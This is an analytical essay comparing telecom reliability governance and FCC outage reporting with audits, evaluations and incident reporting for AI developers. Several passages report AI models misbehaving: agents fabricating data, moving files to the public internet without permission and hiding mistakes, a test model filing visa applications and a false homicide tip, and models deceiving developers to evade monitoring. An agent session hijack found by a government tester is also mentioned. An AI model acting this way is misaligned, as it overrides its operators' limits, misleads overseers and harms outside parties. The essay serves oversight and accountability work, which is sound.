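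A carrier has good reason to keep its weaknesses confidential while it repairs them, and it may tell officials more if competitors and attackers cannot read the answers. The working group wanted the meetings to have the legal protection given to sensitive information about critical infrastructure. That protection keeps information from public release and generally stops agencies from using it to regulate. An official who learned of a serious weakness could have urged the company to fix it, but would have had little power to require a fix.

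Under this design, the public cannot judge the results. Even if every large carrier had attended and answered frankly, customers would have had no direct way to know. The working group wrote in March 2015 that its mechanisms and analysis "validate the advantages of a non-regulatory approach", but this was premature because it was still only proposing the mechanisms. The plan was evidence that the industry would agree to talk to its regulator, but could not yet be evidence that talking made networks safer.

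### Four kinds of check on AI developers

People use "testing", "evaluation" and "audit" loosely for AI, and a developer can truthfully say that outsiders have checked its work even if they have checked only a small part of it. These checks differ mainly in what the checker can see.

| Check | Typical access | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Company's own report | All the company's models, records and staff | What the company found and chose to disclose |
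| Test by an outside evaluator | The model, plus any information the developer shares | What the model can do under the evaluator's tests |
| Test by a government institute | The model, sometimes with safeguards removed, and sometimes official knowledge of threats | Dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, including some that private evaluators cannot judge |
| Audit against the safety framework | Records, staff and systems, as far as the contract allows | Whether the company did what it had promised |

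The regular risk reports that Anthropic promised in 2026 belong to the first kind. Nobody has better access than the company, and companies do sometimes disclose bad news, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta did with their testing incidents. But the company frames the questions and decides when it has answered them. AT&T's statement on the evening of its outage, for example, was true but did not mention the missing peer review.

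An outside evaluator can contradict a company's claims about its model. In August 2025 METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do on their own, published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5. It estimated that the model could succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person a little over two hours, and judged the model unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting autonomously. METR made the measurements itself and saw some of the model's internal reasoning, which ordinary users could not see. But its conclusion about risk relied partly on OpenAI's assurances about how the company had trained the model, and could be wrong if those assurances were. OpenAI also reviewed the report before publication.

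Government institutes can add expertise that the developer lacks. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined the flaws with a trick to mislead the agent could take over its session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. Telecom's voluntary system has mostly lacked this kind of check, in which an outsider finds a specific weakness without waiting for an attack and the company fixes it.

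A government tester can be independent of the company and still be open to political pressure. The US centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a name that uses the administration's preferred term. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. This does not show that anyone altered a result, but it raises the question of who chooses which models the centre tests and what it publishes, especially as the rules of the government's voluntary pre-release reviews remain secret.

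Both kinds of outside test examine the model, whereas an audit examines the company. A test of AT&T's network at 2:41 a.m. on the day of its outage would have found everything working, but a sample of its maintenance records might have shown that employees could load a change without a review. Similarly, a model can pass every test while its developer skips half the steps in its own framework. A company can also keep every promise in a weak framework, and receive a favourable and accurate audit, but still release a dangerous model.

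Auditors have long experience with ordinary company controls but little with the promises in frontier safety frameworks. One newer product is offered jointly by the AICPA, the American accountants' institute, and AIUC, a company that certifies AI agents. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes it as combining a SOC 2 examination, an established review of how a company protects its customers' data and systems, with technical tests that the assessors repeat every quarter. Repeating the tests makes sense because the software changes often. But a certificate for an AI agent does not establish whether a developer would hold back a model that crossed a danger threshold, which is the most important promise in many frameworks.

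Outside groups also grade developers from published documents, though without access they can mainly assess what a company says. Most audits have been voluntary for developers. Some state laws will change that, and in the meantime the six signatories of the White House Accord have promised to hire auditors.

### The Accord's auditors

The Accord had no dates when the companies signed it in September 2026. On 3 December the government's AI task force met the signatories and agreed on some. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. SpaceX now appears in the list of companies in place of xAI, which it owns. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, sets out the commitments:

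- **By 31 December 2026:** form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls.
- **By 31 January 2027:** have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

These commitments are firmer than anything in the 2015 telecom plan. Outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor by a given date, and a company that hasn't would have to explain itself to an administration it wants to please. But the commitments are still voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could sign a contract on 31 December, receive its first report two years later and still have met the deadline for hiring an auditor.

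The order of the dates is also odd, because companies are to hire their auditors a month before they need to have minimum standards for the auditors to apply. The early start could be useful if auditors spend January learning how the company works, but less so if they help write the standards, because they would then assess their own advice. The board committees may also have little to review at first. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, the companies "will aim" to have the committees review compliance by the end of January, when the standards may be days old and the auditors may have found nothing yet.

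The best-known criticism of the audit promise comes from Avani Desai, who would gain from stricter rules as chief executive of Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assessments. In November 2026 she objected that the Accord requires independent assessments without defining who is qualified to make them, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with reviews of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped design its controls, or give an evaluator a task too narrow to cover the main risks. Customers could then mistake a favourable report on a few controls for approval of the whole system.

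Desai discloses the business interest, and the diagnosis does not depend on it. Mascellino reports that the Accord asks for an external "auditor or evaluator", which could mean quite different kinds of work. A company could claim to have met the requirement by hiring a group to test its models for hacking ability, or by hiring accountants to inspect its approval records. The December dates refer only to an auditor, who the White House says would monitor model safety. It is still unclear whether the auditor would examine the model or the company.

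The interest matters more for the remedies. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties, published methods, independent quality reviews and, where appropriate, accreditation. Disclosure would be a small burden on honest assessors and would help anyone who reads a report. The benefit of accreditation is less clear, because established firms already know how to obtain it, while a small research group that is good at finding dangerous abilities in models may not. Strict entry rules adopted now could favour assessors with experience of data protection over those who understand frontier models. Desai acknowledges that both kinds of expertise are necessary, which supports using mixed teams more than licensing any one profession.

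The Accord should define auditor independence, even if the field is too young to prescribe every test. Accountants settled much of the independence question long before AI, and a rule that nobody may audit controls they designed needs no further research. The signatories plan to meet regularly to write audit standards, but if they also write the definition of independence, the companies under audit will decide who counts as independent of them.

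Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can already approve the outside reviewers of the company's risk reports. The trust is still part of Anthropic's own governance, but at least the managers whose work is under review do not have the final say over who reviews it.

The Accord also doesn't specify who, beyond the company's own board, will read the results. Mascellino describes no duty to publish the findings or send them to the government. Confidential reports may encourage employees to speak frankly to auditors, as the telecom working group hoped its meetings would. But if a carrier keeps its weaknesses confidential and its network then fails, it has to report the outage to the FCC, and millions of customers notice. If an AI developer's board fails to act on an audit that found problems, there may be no comparable event that exposes the inaction.

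## How is adoption measured, and what do the figures show?

No published figure appears to exist for the share of applicable practices that US telecom carriers follow, either across the industry or at any one company. The councils surveyed carriers several times, but they pooled the answers and often asked about something other than adoption. In AI, outside researchers have scored companies by name. The fullest study of the 2023 White House commitments gave 16 companies an average of 53%. That figure measures how much evidence the companies had published, which may be quite different from how many promises they kept.

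### How the councils surveyed carriers

An early council surveyed carriers about which practices they had adopted, how fully they had put them in place and whether they found them cost-effective. Scoggin (1996), who worked for an electric utility, described the survey in *On another topic ... :-)*, a message to a mailing list for network operators, but he was still looking for the original report and gave no figures.

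The council's usual method of collecting data is better documented. The FCC's *Outage Reporting and Customer Notification Team Technical Paper* (1996) describes a 1995 survey of how companies monitored their networks, analysed outages and told customers about them. The survey did not ask about the catalogue of practices, but the council used the same collector for all its task groups: Bellcore, the regional telephone companies' joint research firm. Bellcore received the answers under a non-disclosure agreement, removed anything that identified a company, and summarized the answers by industry segment. Bellcore therefore knew which company had given each answer, but the council's team and the public did not.

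The council approached the largest companies, which together served more than 90% of subscribers in each segment. Fifty-five carriers named a contact, and 39 of them (71%) completed the questionnaire. Every local telephone company with a contact replied. Only two of the nine cable companies did, so the team had to add interviews to say much about cable.

Two more companies sent the form back blank. One had a satellite network that was not yet operating, so the questions did not apply and the council left it out of the totals. The other was a cellular company whose monitoring practices varied from one operating area to another. Any survey of adoption would have the same problem, because a national carrier may follow a practice in one city and neglect it in the next, and a form with one answer per company cannot record that.

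The published results are coarse. The summary of whether cellular companies told customers about outages reads "No - majority", so customers could not learn from it whether their own carrier was in the minority that did.

Some later surveys recruited participants more loosely. In 1999 a member of a council subcommittee asked internet providers on the mailing list of NANOG (1999), a group of North American network operators, to take part in a survey of outage data. Providers that answer such an appeal are probably more interested in reliability than those that ignore it. For NRIC's *Homeland Security Public Safety Final Report* (2003), the sixth council surveyed police, fire and other emergency services about their own needs and received 229 replies.

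### What the councils reported

In 2005 the seventh NRIC reviewed 58 practices for emergency calls. NRIC's *Effectiveness of Best Practices for Emergency Communications* (2005) lists three criteria: how widely and how often companies had implemented a practice, how much it contributed to emergency communications, and whether it was technically feasible for its cost. Each practice then received one of three ratings:

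- effective
- effective, but in need of some modification or updating
- no longer effective, with a recommendation to delete it

This October summary doesn't give the number of practices in each class or any implementation rate. The reviewers were still refining their ratings for a final report due in December.

A single rating also doesn't show whether a practice did badly because few carriers used it, in which case a council might want to promote it, or because it did little good, in which case the council would want to delete it. The reviewers had found the 58 practices by keyword search and left out any with a broader scope. That probably excluded general advice on backup power, although a cell site that has lost electricity cannot carry emergency calls.

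The same council surveyed wireless and data-network companies about how effective the practices were. The chart of survey results in NRIC's *Focus Group 3 Final Report* (2005) shows only the number of respondents, not their answers. That number had risen by 52%, and the chart's scale stops at 40. A note on participation in the two groups reads, "Interest waned at the end. Concerns of regulation were voiced."

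Those concerns could easily distort an adoption survey. If few carriers report following a practice, the FCC has a reason to require it, and if nearly all do, the FCC can say that a requirement would cost little. Keeping the council surveys confidential did not remove this risk, because pooled figures are enough to justify an industry-wide rule.

In January 2011, a CSRIC working group produced a report called *Best Practice Implementation*. ATIS's index of council reports lists two sets of supporting files with it: spreadsheets that rank the practices, and tables from a benchmark survey of "educational awareness". Neither measures adoption, because an engineer can know about a practice and consider it critical while working for a company that has not adopted it.

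CSRIC took a more promising approach to internet security. In March 2012 it unanimously adopted recommendations on routing, on the domain name system (which turns website names into numerical addresses) and on botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. A year later it proposed metrics for judging their effect, and the FCC began working out how to collect and analyse the data. Outsiders can observe some of these measures without a survey. For example, an engineer with an ordinary customer's connection can test whether an internet provider checks the digital signatures that protect website addresses. Outsiders can't use such a test to find out whether a carrier's employees review each other's maintenance plans.

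Council leaders were nevertheless confident that the practices worked. In *The Role of Best Practices in Protecting the Public Communications Infrastructure*, Rauscher (2003), the chair of two council groups, told a standards conference that "When implemented, Best Practices are effective". The evidence on the slides was outage trends. Testing the claim directly would require comparing carriers that followed a practice with carriers that did not. The FCC had outage reports from named companies, but the councils pooled their survey results, so it had no company-level adoption figures to compare with those reports.

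### The denominator problem

Even when carriers answer honestly, an adoption rate depends on which practices are in the denominator. Suppose a catalogue contains 100 practices, 60 of them apply to a particular carrier, and the carrier has put 54 of those in place. Its adoption rate is 90 percent if only the applicable practices are counted, but 54 percent if the whole catalogue is.

| Method of counting | Calculation | Rate |
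|---|---|---|
| Only applicable practices | 54 ÷ 60 | 90% |
| The whole catalogue | 54 ÷ 100 | 54% |
| The whole catalogue, with inapplicable practices counted as met | 94 ÷ 100 | 94% |
| Only applicable practices, after the carrier relabels its six gaps "not applicable" | 54 ÷ 54 | 100% |

The 90% figure is the fairest of these because it counts only the practices that apply to each company, so a satellite company is not marked down for skipping practices on burying cable. But it depends on carriers judging honestly which practices apply to them. The 2005 wireless group advised having experts assess whether each practice applied before implementing it. This is sound engineering advice, since a company's own staff know its network best, but it also lets a carrier raise its adoption rate by deciding that an expensive practice does not apply.

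Suppose that one of the six missing practices is critical. The carrier has not given an emergency-call centre a second, physically separate circuit, so a single digging accident could cut off the centre's calls. The carrier's adoption rate is still 90%. A competitor with 45 of the 60 practices in place has a rate of 75%, but if its gaps all concern routine maintenance, people who need an ambulance are probably better off with the competitor.

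A surveyor could use the priority grades that ATIS publishes to report critical practices separately. That would help, but a percentage can still hide a missing critical practice. If ten of the 60 practices are critical and the carrier has nine of them, its rate for critical practices is again 90%. A list of the missing critical practices, with the carrier's reason for each, would be more useful than a rate.

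The catalogue also changes between surveys. *Cyber Security Best Practices* (Agcaoili and Toretti, 2011) presented a CSRIC revision that expanded the 2004 list of 187 cyber practices to 397, classed as 41% new, 41% modified and 18% unchanged. (Those shares imply about 234 older practices rather than 187, so the group presumably split some or listed them under more than one heading.) A carrier that had followed the entire 2004 list and then changed nothing could be sure of meeting only the unchanged 18%. Its adoption rate could have fallen sharply even though its network was no less secure. A fair comparison over time would need to follow a fixed set of practices and report the new ones separately.

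Large carriers also adapt practices instead of copying them. A document from the trade association USTelecom (2017) quotes Verizon as saying that it examines the councils' practices along with more than a dozen other standards, and "creates its own set of practices" to suit its network rather than following all of them. The councils have always allowed this, but a surveyor would need to know a good deal about Verizon's network to decide whether its version of a practice counts as adoption.

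### Scores for the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies that signed the 2023 commitments. It divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the commitments' wording. A company received a point if its own public documents, up to 31 December 2024, contained enough evidence that it had met the indicator. Leaks, news reports and outside analyses did not count. Indicators that concerned a particular model applied to each company's flagship model.

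Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 363 (76%), and the whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from vague wording. One commitment, for example, asks companies to work on "protecting children". The researchers credited helpful steps even when a company also undermined them, so Meta got the point for its partnerships with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

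The average score was 53.3% and the median 50%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple scored lowest, at 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Results also varied widely by subject.

| Commitment or indicator | Result |
|---|---|
| Reporting what a model can do | All 16 companies |
| Marking or tracing AI-made images and audio | 92% on average |
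| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% on average |
| Protecting model weights | 17% on average |
| Testing for every kind of risk the commitment names | 2 companies (OpenAI and Anthropic) |
| Sharing non-public information with the government | 2 companies (OpenAI and Anthropic) |
| Having a programme to detect insider threats | 1 company (Anthropic) |
| Helping citizens understand AI | No company |

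Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model. The study gives the companies' average score for protecting weights as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The lower figure fits the individual company scores, in which eleven companies met none of the three indicators and three met two, leaving Amazon and Google with one indicator each.

The score for marking images and audio is high partly because half of the companies did not make models that produce either, and Wang and colleagues generally counted the indicators as met for those companies. The other eight averaged 84%, which is still good. Counting the indicators this way can have a larger effect on a single company's total. For example, a company with 11 points out of 30, four of them for marking images it never produces, would score 37%. Without those four indicators, it would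 have 7 out of 26, or 27%.

The same kind of mismatch can lower a company's score for model weight security. The researchers acknowledge that extra security for weights seems an inappropriate demand on companies that largely do not develop models. But the commitments included it for every signatory, and the researchers scored companies accordingly. Telecom-style labels showing which kind of company each practice applies to would have avoided much of this problem.

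OpenAI met 25 of the 30 indicators (83%), but the five it missed included an important one, having a programme to detect insider threats. The total gives that indicator the same weight as supporting public education about AI. OpenAI may well have had such a programme in 2024 without describing it in public, so the lack of evidence does not prove that its security was lacking. The programme would still be the obvious thing to ask about, but a reader can't tell from the 83% that this indicator was missed.

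A low score is much stronger evidence that a company disclosed little than that it broke its word. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, so a company's main objection could be that it never promised to publish most of this evidence. Wang and colleagues accept that companies may have kept promises without documenting them, and that publishing every detail of how they guard their weights could help thieves. But they argue that the companies made the promises in public and could usually disclose more without harming themselves. This is a good argument for scoring openness, and Anthropic did disclose that it had an insider-risk programme without harming its security.

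The study also found that Frontier Model Forum members averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies, and that the companies that signed in July 2023 scored higher than those that signed in September. These findings largely overlap, because six of the seven July signatories belonged to the Forum by the end of 2024. The seventh, Inflection, scored 36.7%, below the September group's average of 44.6%. Signing early therefore does not seem to have made much difference in itself. Membership may not have either, since the Forum's members include some of the largest AI companies, which have more staff to write and publish safety documents.

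### Counting safety frameworks

The simplest measure for the Seoul commitments of 2024 is the number of companies that have published a safety framework, which every signatory promised to do. Williams and Freund counted twelve, including Anthropic, in their commentary on Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its framework. Because a company can publish a framework without having signed the commitments, this count doesn't show that 75% of the sixteen original signatories have complied. A proper count would start from the list of signatories and check whether each has published a framework.

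Such a count would still be a limited test. Anthropic's rewrite would not have changed the total, because the company had a framework before and after. A detailed framework and a two-page statement would also count the same unless someone set minimum contents.

### Publishing, following and reducing risk

Most of the available figures cover only whether companies have published a policy, or what they say about themselves. A company may not follow the policy it publishes, and following it may not make anyone safer.

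Telecom surveys could in principle reflect actual conduct more accurately, because respondents can consult maintenance records or ask the engineers, which no outside researcher can do. But nobody checked the answers, and even a conscientious respondent may describe a written procedure, such as AT&T's peer review, that employees do not always follow. The councils also removed the carriers' names, so customers and competitors were unlikely to notice if a carrier exaggerated.

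AI scorecards put more pressure on companies because low scores appear next to well-known company names. They also favour companies that write a lot about safety. All 16 companies received a point for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to a consortium run by a US government institute. Only seven received the next point, which required evidence that a forum they belonged to shared information about risks.

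Researchers can also question companies and publish each company's replies under its name. The journalist Melissa Heikkilä did this for *MIT Technology Review* in 2024, and six of the first seven White House signatories answered, according to Wang and colleagues. Heikkilä found evidence of progress on testing and watermarking, but less on information sharing and public reporting. The 2025 scores are broadly consistent with her findings, although the replies were brief and the companies chose what to include.

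Telecom carriers can be scored by name. Ranking Digital Rights has scored telecom and technology companies since 2015 on how well they respect users' rights. Wang and colleagues cite a study of its 2018 index, which found that the scores gave campaigners clear, newsworthy information to use. A public list of each carrier's missing security practices would be more dangerous, because attackers could read it too. There is less reason to keep secret, for example, whether a carrier has a tested plan for undoing network changes.

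It is hardest to show that a practice reduces risk. After the 2012 windstorm, FCC staff could trace 911 failures to neglected practices, but a researcher who reads an AI company's security policy has no comparable event to work from. Even if an outside audit proved that the company follows the policy, it would not show how many thefts the policy had prevented.

A high adoption rate also does not show that a commitment changed anything. All 16 AI companies reported what their models could do, but Wang and colleagues point out that companies have commercial reasons to advertise this. The same doubt applies to council practices that record what carriers already do. Measuring a commitment's effect requires knowing what each company did before it signed. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment on what they have done to meet it and what they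 changed as a result.

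## How do failures get reported and turned into new practices?

A telephone carrier that suffers a large network failure has to notify the FCC within hours and explain the cause within a month. FCC staff and industry engineers then look for patterns in the reports, and may write, revise or repeat a practice. AI developers have a growing number of places to report failures. But most of their legal duties to report apply only after deaths, injuries or other serious harm, and most of the failures that companies disclosed in 2026 did not cause harm that serious.

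### When an outage becomes reportable

Under the most common threshold, a carrier must report an outage that lasts at least 30 minutes and potentially affects at least 900,000 user-minutes, which is the number of users multiplied by the number of minutes. For example, a fault that cuts off 20,000 users for 45 minutes amounts to exactly 900,000 user-minutes, so the carrier has to report it.

| Users cut off | Duration | User-minutes | Reportable? |
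|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 45 minutes | 900,000 | Yes, just |
| 20,000 | 44 minutes | 880,000 | No |
| 1,000 | 15 hours | 900,000 | Yes |
| 60,000 | 20 minutes | 1,200,000 | No, because it is too short |

The word "potentially" makes the calculation much easier, because a carrier counts everyone who lost service and does not have to work out how many of them tried to make a call. So an outage at 3 a.m. generally counts as much as one at noon.

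A user-minute threshold alone would miss some small but dangerous failures, so the FCC has other triggers. For example, a carrier must report a 30-minute failure of the specialised switches that route 911 calls, whatever the number of user-minutes.

### From a report to a practice

For telephone and wireless carriers, the process usually runs as follows:

1. Within two hours of discovering a reportable outage, the carrier sends the FCC a short notification.
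2. Within three days, it files an initial report with what it has learned so far.
3. Within 30 days, it files a final report on the root cause and the repairs. It also names any best practices that might have prevented the outage.
4. FCC staff look for trends across the reports and discuss them with the industry.
5. A council or ATIS writes or revises a practice, or the FCC reminds carriers of an existing one.

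The early deadlines let the FCC respond while an emergency is still going on, and the later one gives engineers time to find the cause. The final report's list of practices connects the failure to the catalogue. FCC staff used those lists to choose the 23 practices in their 2017 reminder to small carriers.

The industry does much of its part of this work in ATIS's Network Reliability Steering Committee. The committee says on its web page, *NRSC*, that it holds quarterly public meetings with the FCC, that one of its subcommittees maintains the best practices, and that it provides information to help "minimize the number of agency rule-makings and mandates". Its members therefore have a reason to respond to a bad trend with new guidance before the FCC makes a rule. This incentive can produce useful guidance quickly, but it also gives members a reason not to conclude that guidance has failed.

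In April 2017 the committee set up a group to find out why internet-phone providers were reporting more outages. The group found no single cause that anyone could act on, reported this to the FCC in the second quarter of 2018, and closed. In May 2017 the committee set up another group to improve the notices that emergency-call centres receive during 911 outages. That group published a standard template in June 2018 and a procedure for keeping the centres' contact details up to date in November 2019.

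The template took 13 months and the procedure took 30. That pace is tolerable for a notice whose purpose hardly changes from year to year, but it would be slow for frontier AI, where a developer can replace its leading model several times in 30 months.

### Who may read the reports

Outage reports were once public. In 2004 the FCC decided to presume them confidential, largely because a detailed record of what fails and where could help someone planning an attack. Carriers also did not want competitors to read them.

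The FCC still sees everything carriers report, and it can publish its own findings after a major failure, as it did with AT&T in 2024. But customers cannot compare two carriers' records, and independent researchers cannot check what FCC staff or the industry conclude from the trends.

State agencies have been able to apply for access to outage information since 2022. They may publish totals that combine data from at least four providers and identify none of them. The FCC's *Resilient Networks; Disruptions to Communications* (2025) proposed removing some remaining barriers to sharing this information with the states.

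Pooling would protect AI developers much less. The White House Accord has only six signatories, so readers could often guess which company a pooled figure reflected, and they might recognize the developer behind an unusual incident even if it wasn't named. An AI regulator would probably have to choose more openly between publishing an incident and keeping it secret.

### Do outage trends show that the practices work?

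Outage trends are weak evidence that the practices work, because the number of reports can change a great deal even when reliability has not.

Suppose a carrier has 100 switches, each serving 12,000 users, and ten of them fail in a year for 45 minutes each. Each failure amounts to 540,000 lost user-minutes, which is below the reporting threshold, so the carrier reports none of them. The carrier then moves its customers onto 50 switches, each serving 24,000 users. The next year, the same share of switches fails, again for 45 minutes each. There are now five failures of 1,080,000 user-minutes each, and the carrier has to report all of them. Customers lose 5.4 million user-minutes in each year, but the number of reports rises from zero to five.

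Changes to the rules have a similar effect. The FCC extended outage reporting to wireless, cable and satellite providers in 2004 and to internet-phone providers in 2012, and each extension added outages that had not been counted before. The rise that ATIS investigated in 2017 could have reflected worse networks, more internet-phone customers or more diligent reporting. ATIS could not identify the cause, even with help from the engineers who ran those networks.

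Another problem is that councils and FCC staff tend to stress a practice after a bad run of outages. If the run was partly bad luck, the next year will probably be better even if carriers change nothing.

Storms make outages even harder to count. The FCC runs a separate system for daily reports during disasters, and in 2025 it proposed suspending ordinary outage reports for carriers that file on time in a simplified version of that system. This would spare engineers from describing the same damage twice, but anyone studying trends would need to combine the two sets of data. Otherwise, networks could look more reliable in a stormy year than they were.

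Without company-level adoption figures, the FCC cannot get around these problems by comparing carriers that followed a practice with carriers that did not.

### What the law requires of AI developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a frontier developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority. The law covers four situations:

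- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

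Only the deception clause applies before anyone is hurt. If a thief copied the weights of a frontier model, the theft clause would not require the developer to report it until the theft led to an injury. By then the state could do little to contain it. The equivalent in telecom would be to report a failed 911 switch only after a caller had died.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Its amended definition of such incidents closely follows California's, so New York officials will hear about mostly the same few events, but sooner.

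The European Union's AI Act covers more kinds of harm. Companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

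The EU's code of practice adds deadlines for companies that sign it. They have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach (including theft of model weights), ten for a death, and fifteen for most other serious harm. They must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. This is the closest AI equivalent to the FCC's sequence, because a company has to report before it fully understands what went wrong.

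### Voluntary reports between companies

The Frontier Model Forum's members can share information about much less serious matters under their March 2025 agreement. For example, a member can warn the others about a way past a model's safeguards before anyone has used it to do harm. These warnings must be confidential because a public one could teach attackers the method. The Forum issued a progress update on the exchange in February 2026.

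In an issue brief on formal incident reporting, the Frontier Model Forum recommends defining reportable incidents with a clear scope, based on evidence about harms. It argues that not every anomaly, near miss or false alarm should be reportable, though such events may still matter for safety. The Forum's members benefit from a high threshold because they would have to file the reports. The principle is still sound, since the FCC doesn't need a report on every dropped call either.

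On 11 August 2026, the Open Secure AI Alliance, led by the chipmaker Nvidia, published the most detailed proposal for a common format, a draft plan for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* describes the draft as a starting point for discussion. More than 120 organisations belong to the alliance, but Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA’s Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names*, pointed out gaps in its membership.

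SAFE members would have to report an AI system that accessed or exploited someone else's systems without authorisation, leaked confidential information, or kept probing a live target after its operator suspected that the activity was unauthorised. This list comes from 凤凰网科技's *AI智能体失控引担忧 英伟达等120家组织提议建立事故追踪机制* (2026), a Chinese summary of Axios reporting.

According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), the draft also covers certain near misses and requires members to preserve evidence, such as a model's prompts and the record of its actions. Members would follow this timetable:

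- **As soon as possible:** tell the organisations affected.
- **Within four business days:** send SAFE a confidential first report.
- **Within 30 days:** publish a preliminary account of the facts, when appropriate.
- **Within 90 days:** give an update on repairs.

Cybersecurity Dive adds that members would have 72 hours to notify customers of a credible exposure of their data.

SAFE would analyse the reports for recurring failures and recommend shared controls, much as the ATIS committee does. But SAFE members would normally publish an account within 30 days, whereas a carrier's final report stays confidential. The draft also states that "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", even if the AI system appeared to be in a simulation. That clause would have mattered in 2026, when Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* described four cases in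 which Claude models had been told that they were in a simulation but had access to the open internet.

The draft's weakest point is that it offers companies no formal legal protection for what they disclose. Nvidia's deputy security chief, Julien Soriano, said there had been almost no resistance and many organisations wanted to join. But joining is easy while the plan is a draft, and a company's lawyers may object when the company has four days to describe its own model's break-in to a group that includes its competitors.

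Individual developers have begun to publish incidents under rules they set themselves. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, released in September 2026, sets out how the company will track, investigate and disclose misaligned behaviour by its models. OpenAI published six reports with it. The agents had made up data, moved files onto the public internet without permission and hidden mistakes, according to Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*. It is not clear that any of this would have counted as a critical safety incident in California, so the voluntary framework gave the public information that the law probably would not have. However, OpenAI decides what qualifies and can change that decision.

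### The White House demand of October 2026

On 8 October 2026 Anthropic told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 20 applications for non-immigrant visas through the public form on the department's website, one in May and the rest in August. A department official said the department had processed none of the applications and that nobody had hacked its systems. Police in Philadelphia said separately that an Anthropic model had sent them a false tip about a homicide.

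The next day the leaders of the White House's AI task force told all AI companies that they "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. Their statement, which *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) printed in full, called this process "not optional" and warned that the task force would not tolerate delay. Anthropic had discovered the incidents in late September, so it had taken up to about two weeks to report them.

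Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published the same day, describes several kinds of unintended behaviour and reports that they had minimal real-world impact. Anthropic withheld the names of the affected organisations at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The FCC gives much the same reason for keeping outage reports confidential.

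The demand appears to have no legal force of its own. The task force cited no statute, and Curi and colleagues noted that it had not made clear how it would enforce the demand or penalise companies. A federal agency normally needs authority from Congress to make a binding rule, and has to publish a proposal and take comments first, which the task force had not done. According to a Bloomberg report cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting on 15 October.

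Companies still have good reasons to comply. The task force's leaders include the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which can investigate them, and a Pentagon undersecretary, whose department can buy their products. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called the demand a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI developers. But this kind of pressure is hard to predict. Charter paid $15 million in 2024 for breaking written rules on outage reports, whereas an AI developer cannot look up what counts as an incident, what deadline "immediately" sets, or what would happen if it did not report.

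The Pentagon undersecretary, Emil Michael, is to build the reporting system. Stan writes that it should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and other issues. The task force's meeting also started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI. Michael's hardest job may be setting a threshold for reporting. People try to jailbreak popular models all the time, and if companies reported every successful attempt, officials could easily miss the serious ones.

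The visa applications provide a simple test of the other arrangements.

| Scheme | First report due | Who receives it | Would the visa applications count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days | State emergency services office | No: they hurt nobody and showed no clear rise in catastrophic risk |
| New York, from 2027 | 72 hours | Office in the state's financial regulator | No, for the same reasons |
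| EU | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | AI Office | Probably not: they did no serious harm |
| SAFE draft | Four business days | The exchange | Unclear: the form was open to the public, but the model had no authority to submit it |
| White House demand | Immediately | Task force | Yes |

The incident that prompted the White House to demand reports would therefore probably not have triggered any of the three reporting laws, even if all three had been in force and applied to it. The laws were meant mainly for catastrophes. The White House reacted to an embarrassing but fairly harmless event that also showed that a developer did not fully control its model. A system for learning from failures needs reports of such events, because they should be much more common than catastrophes.

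### What could serve as AI's user-minute?

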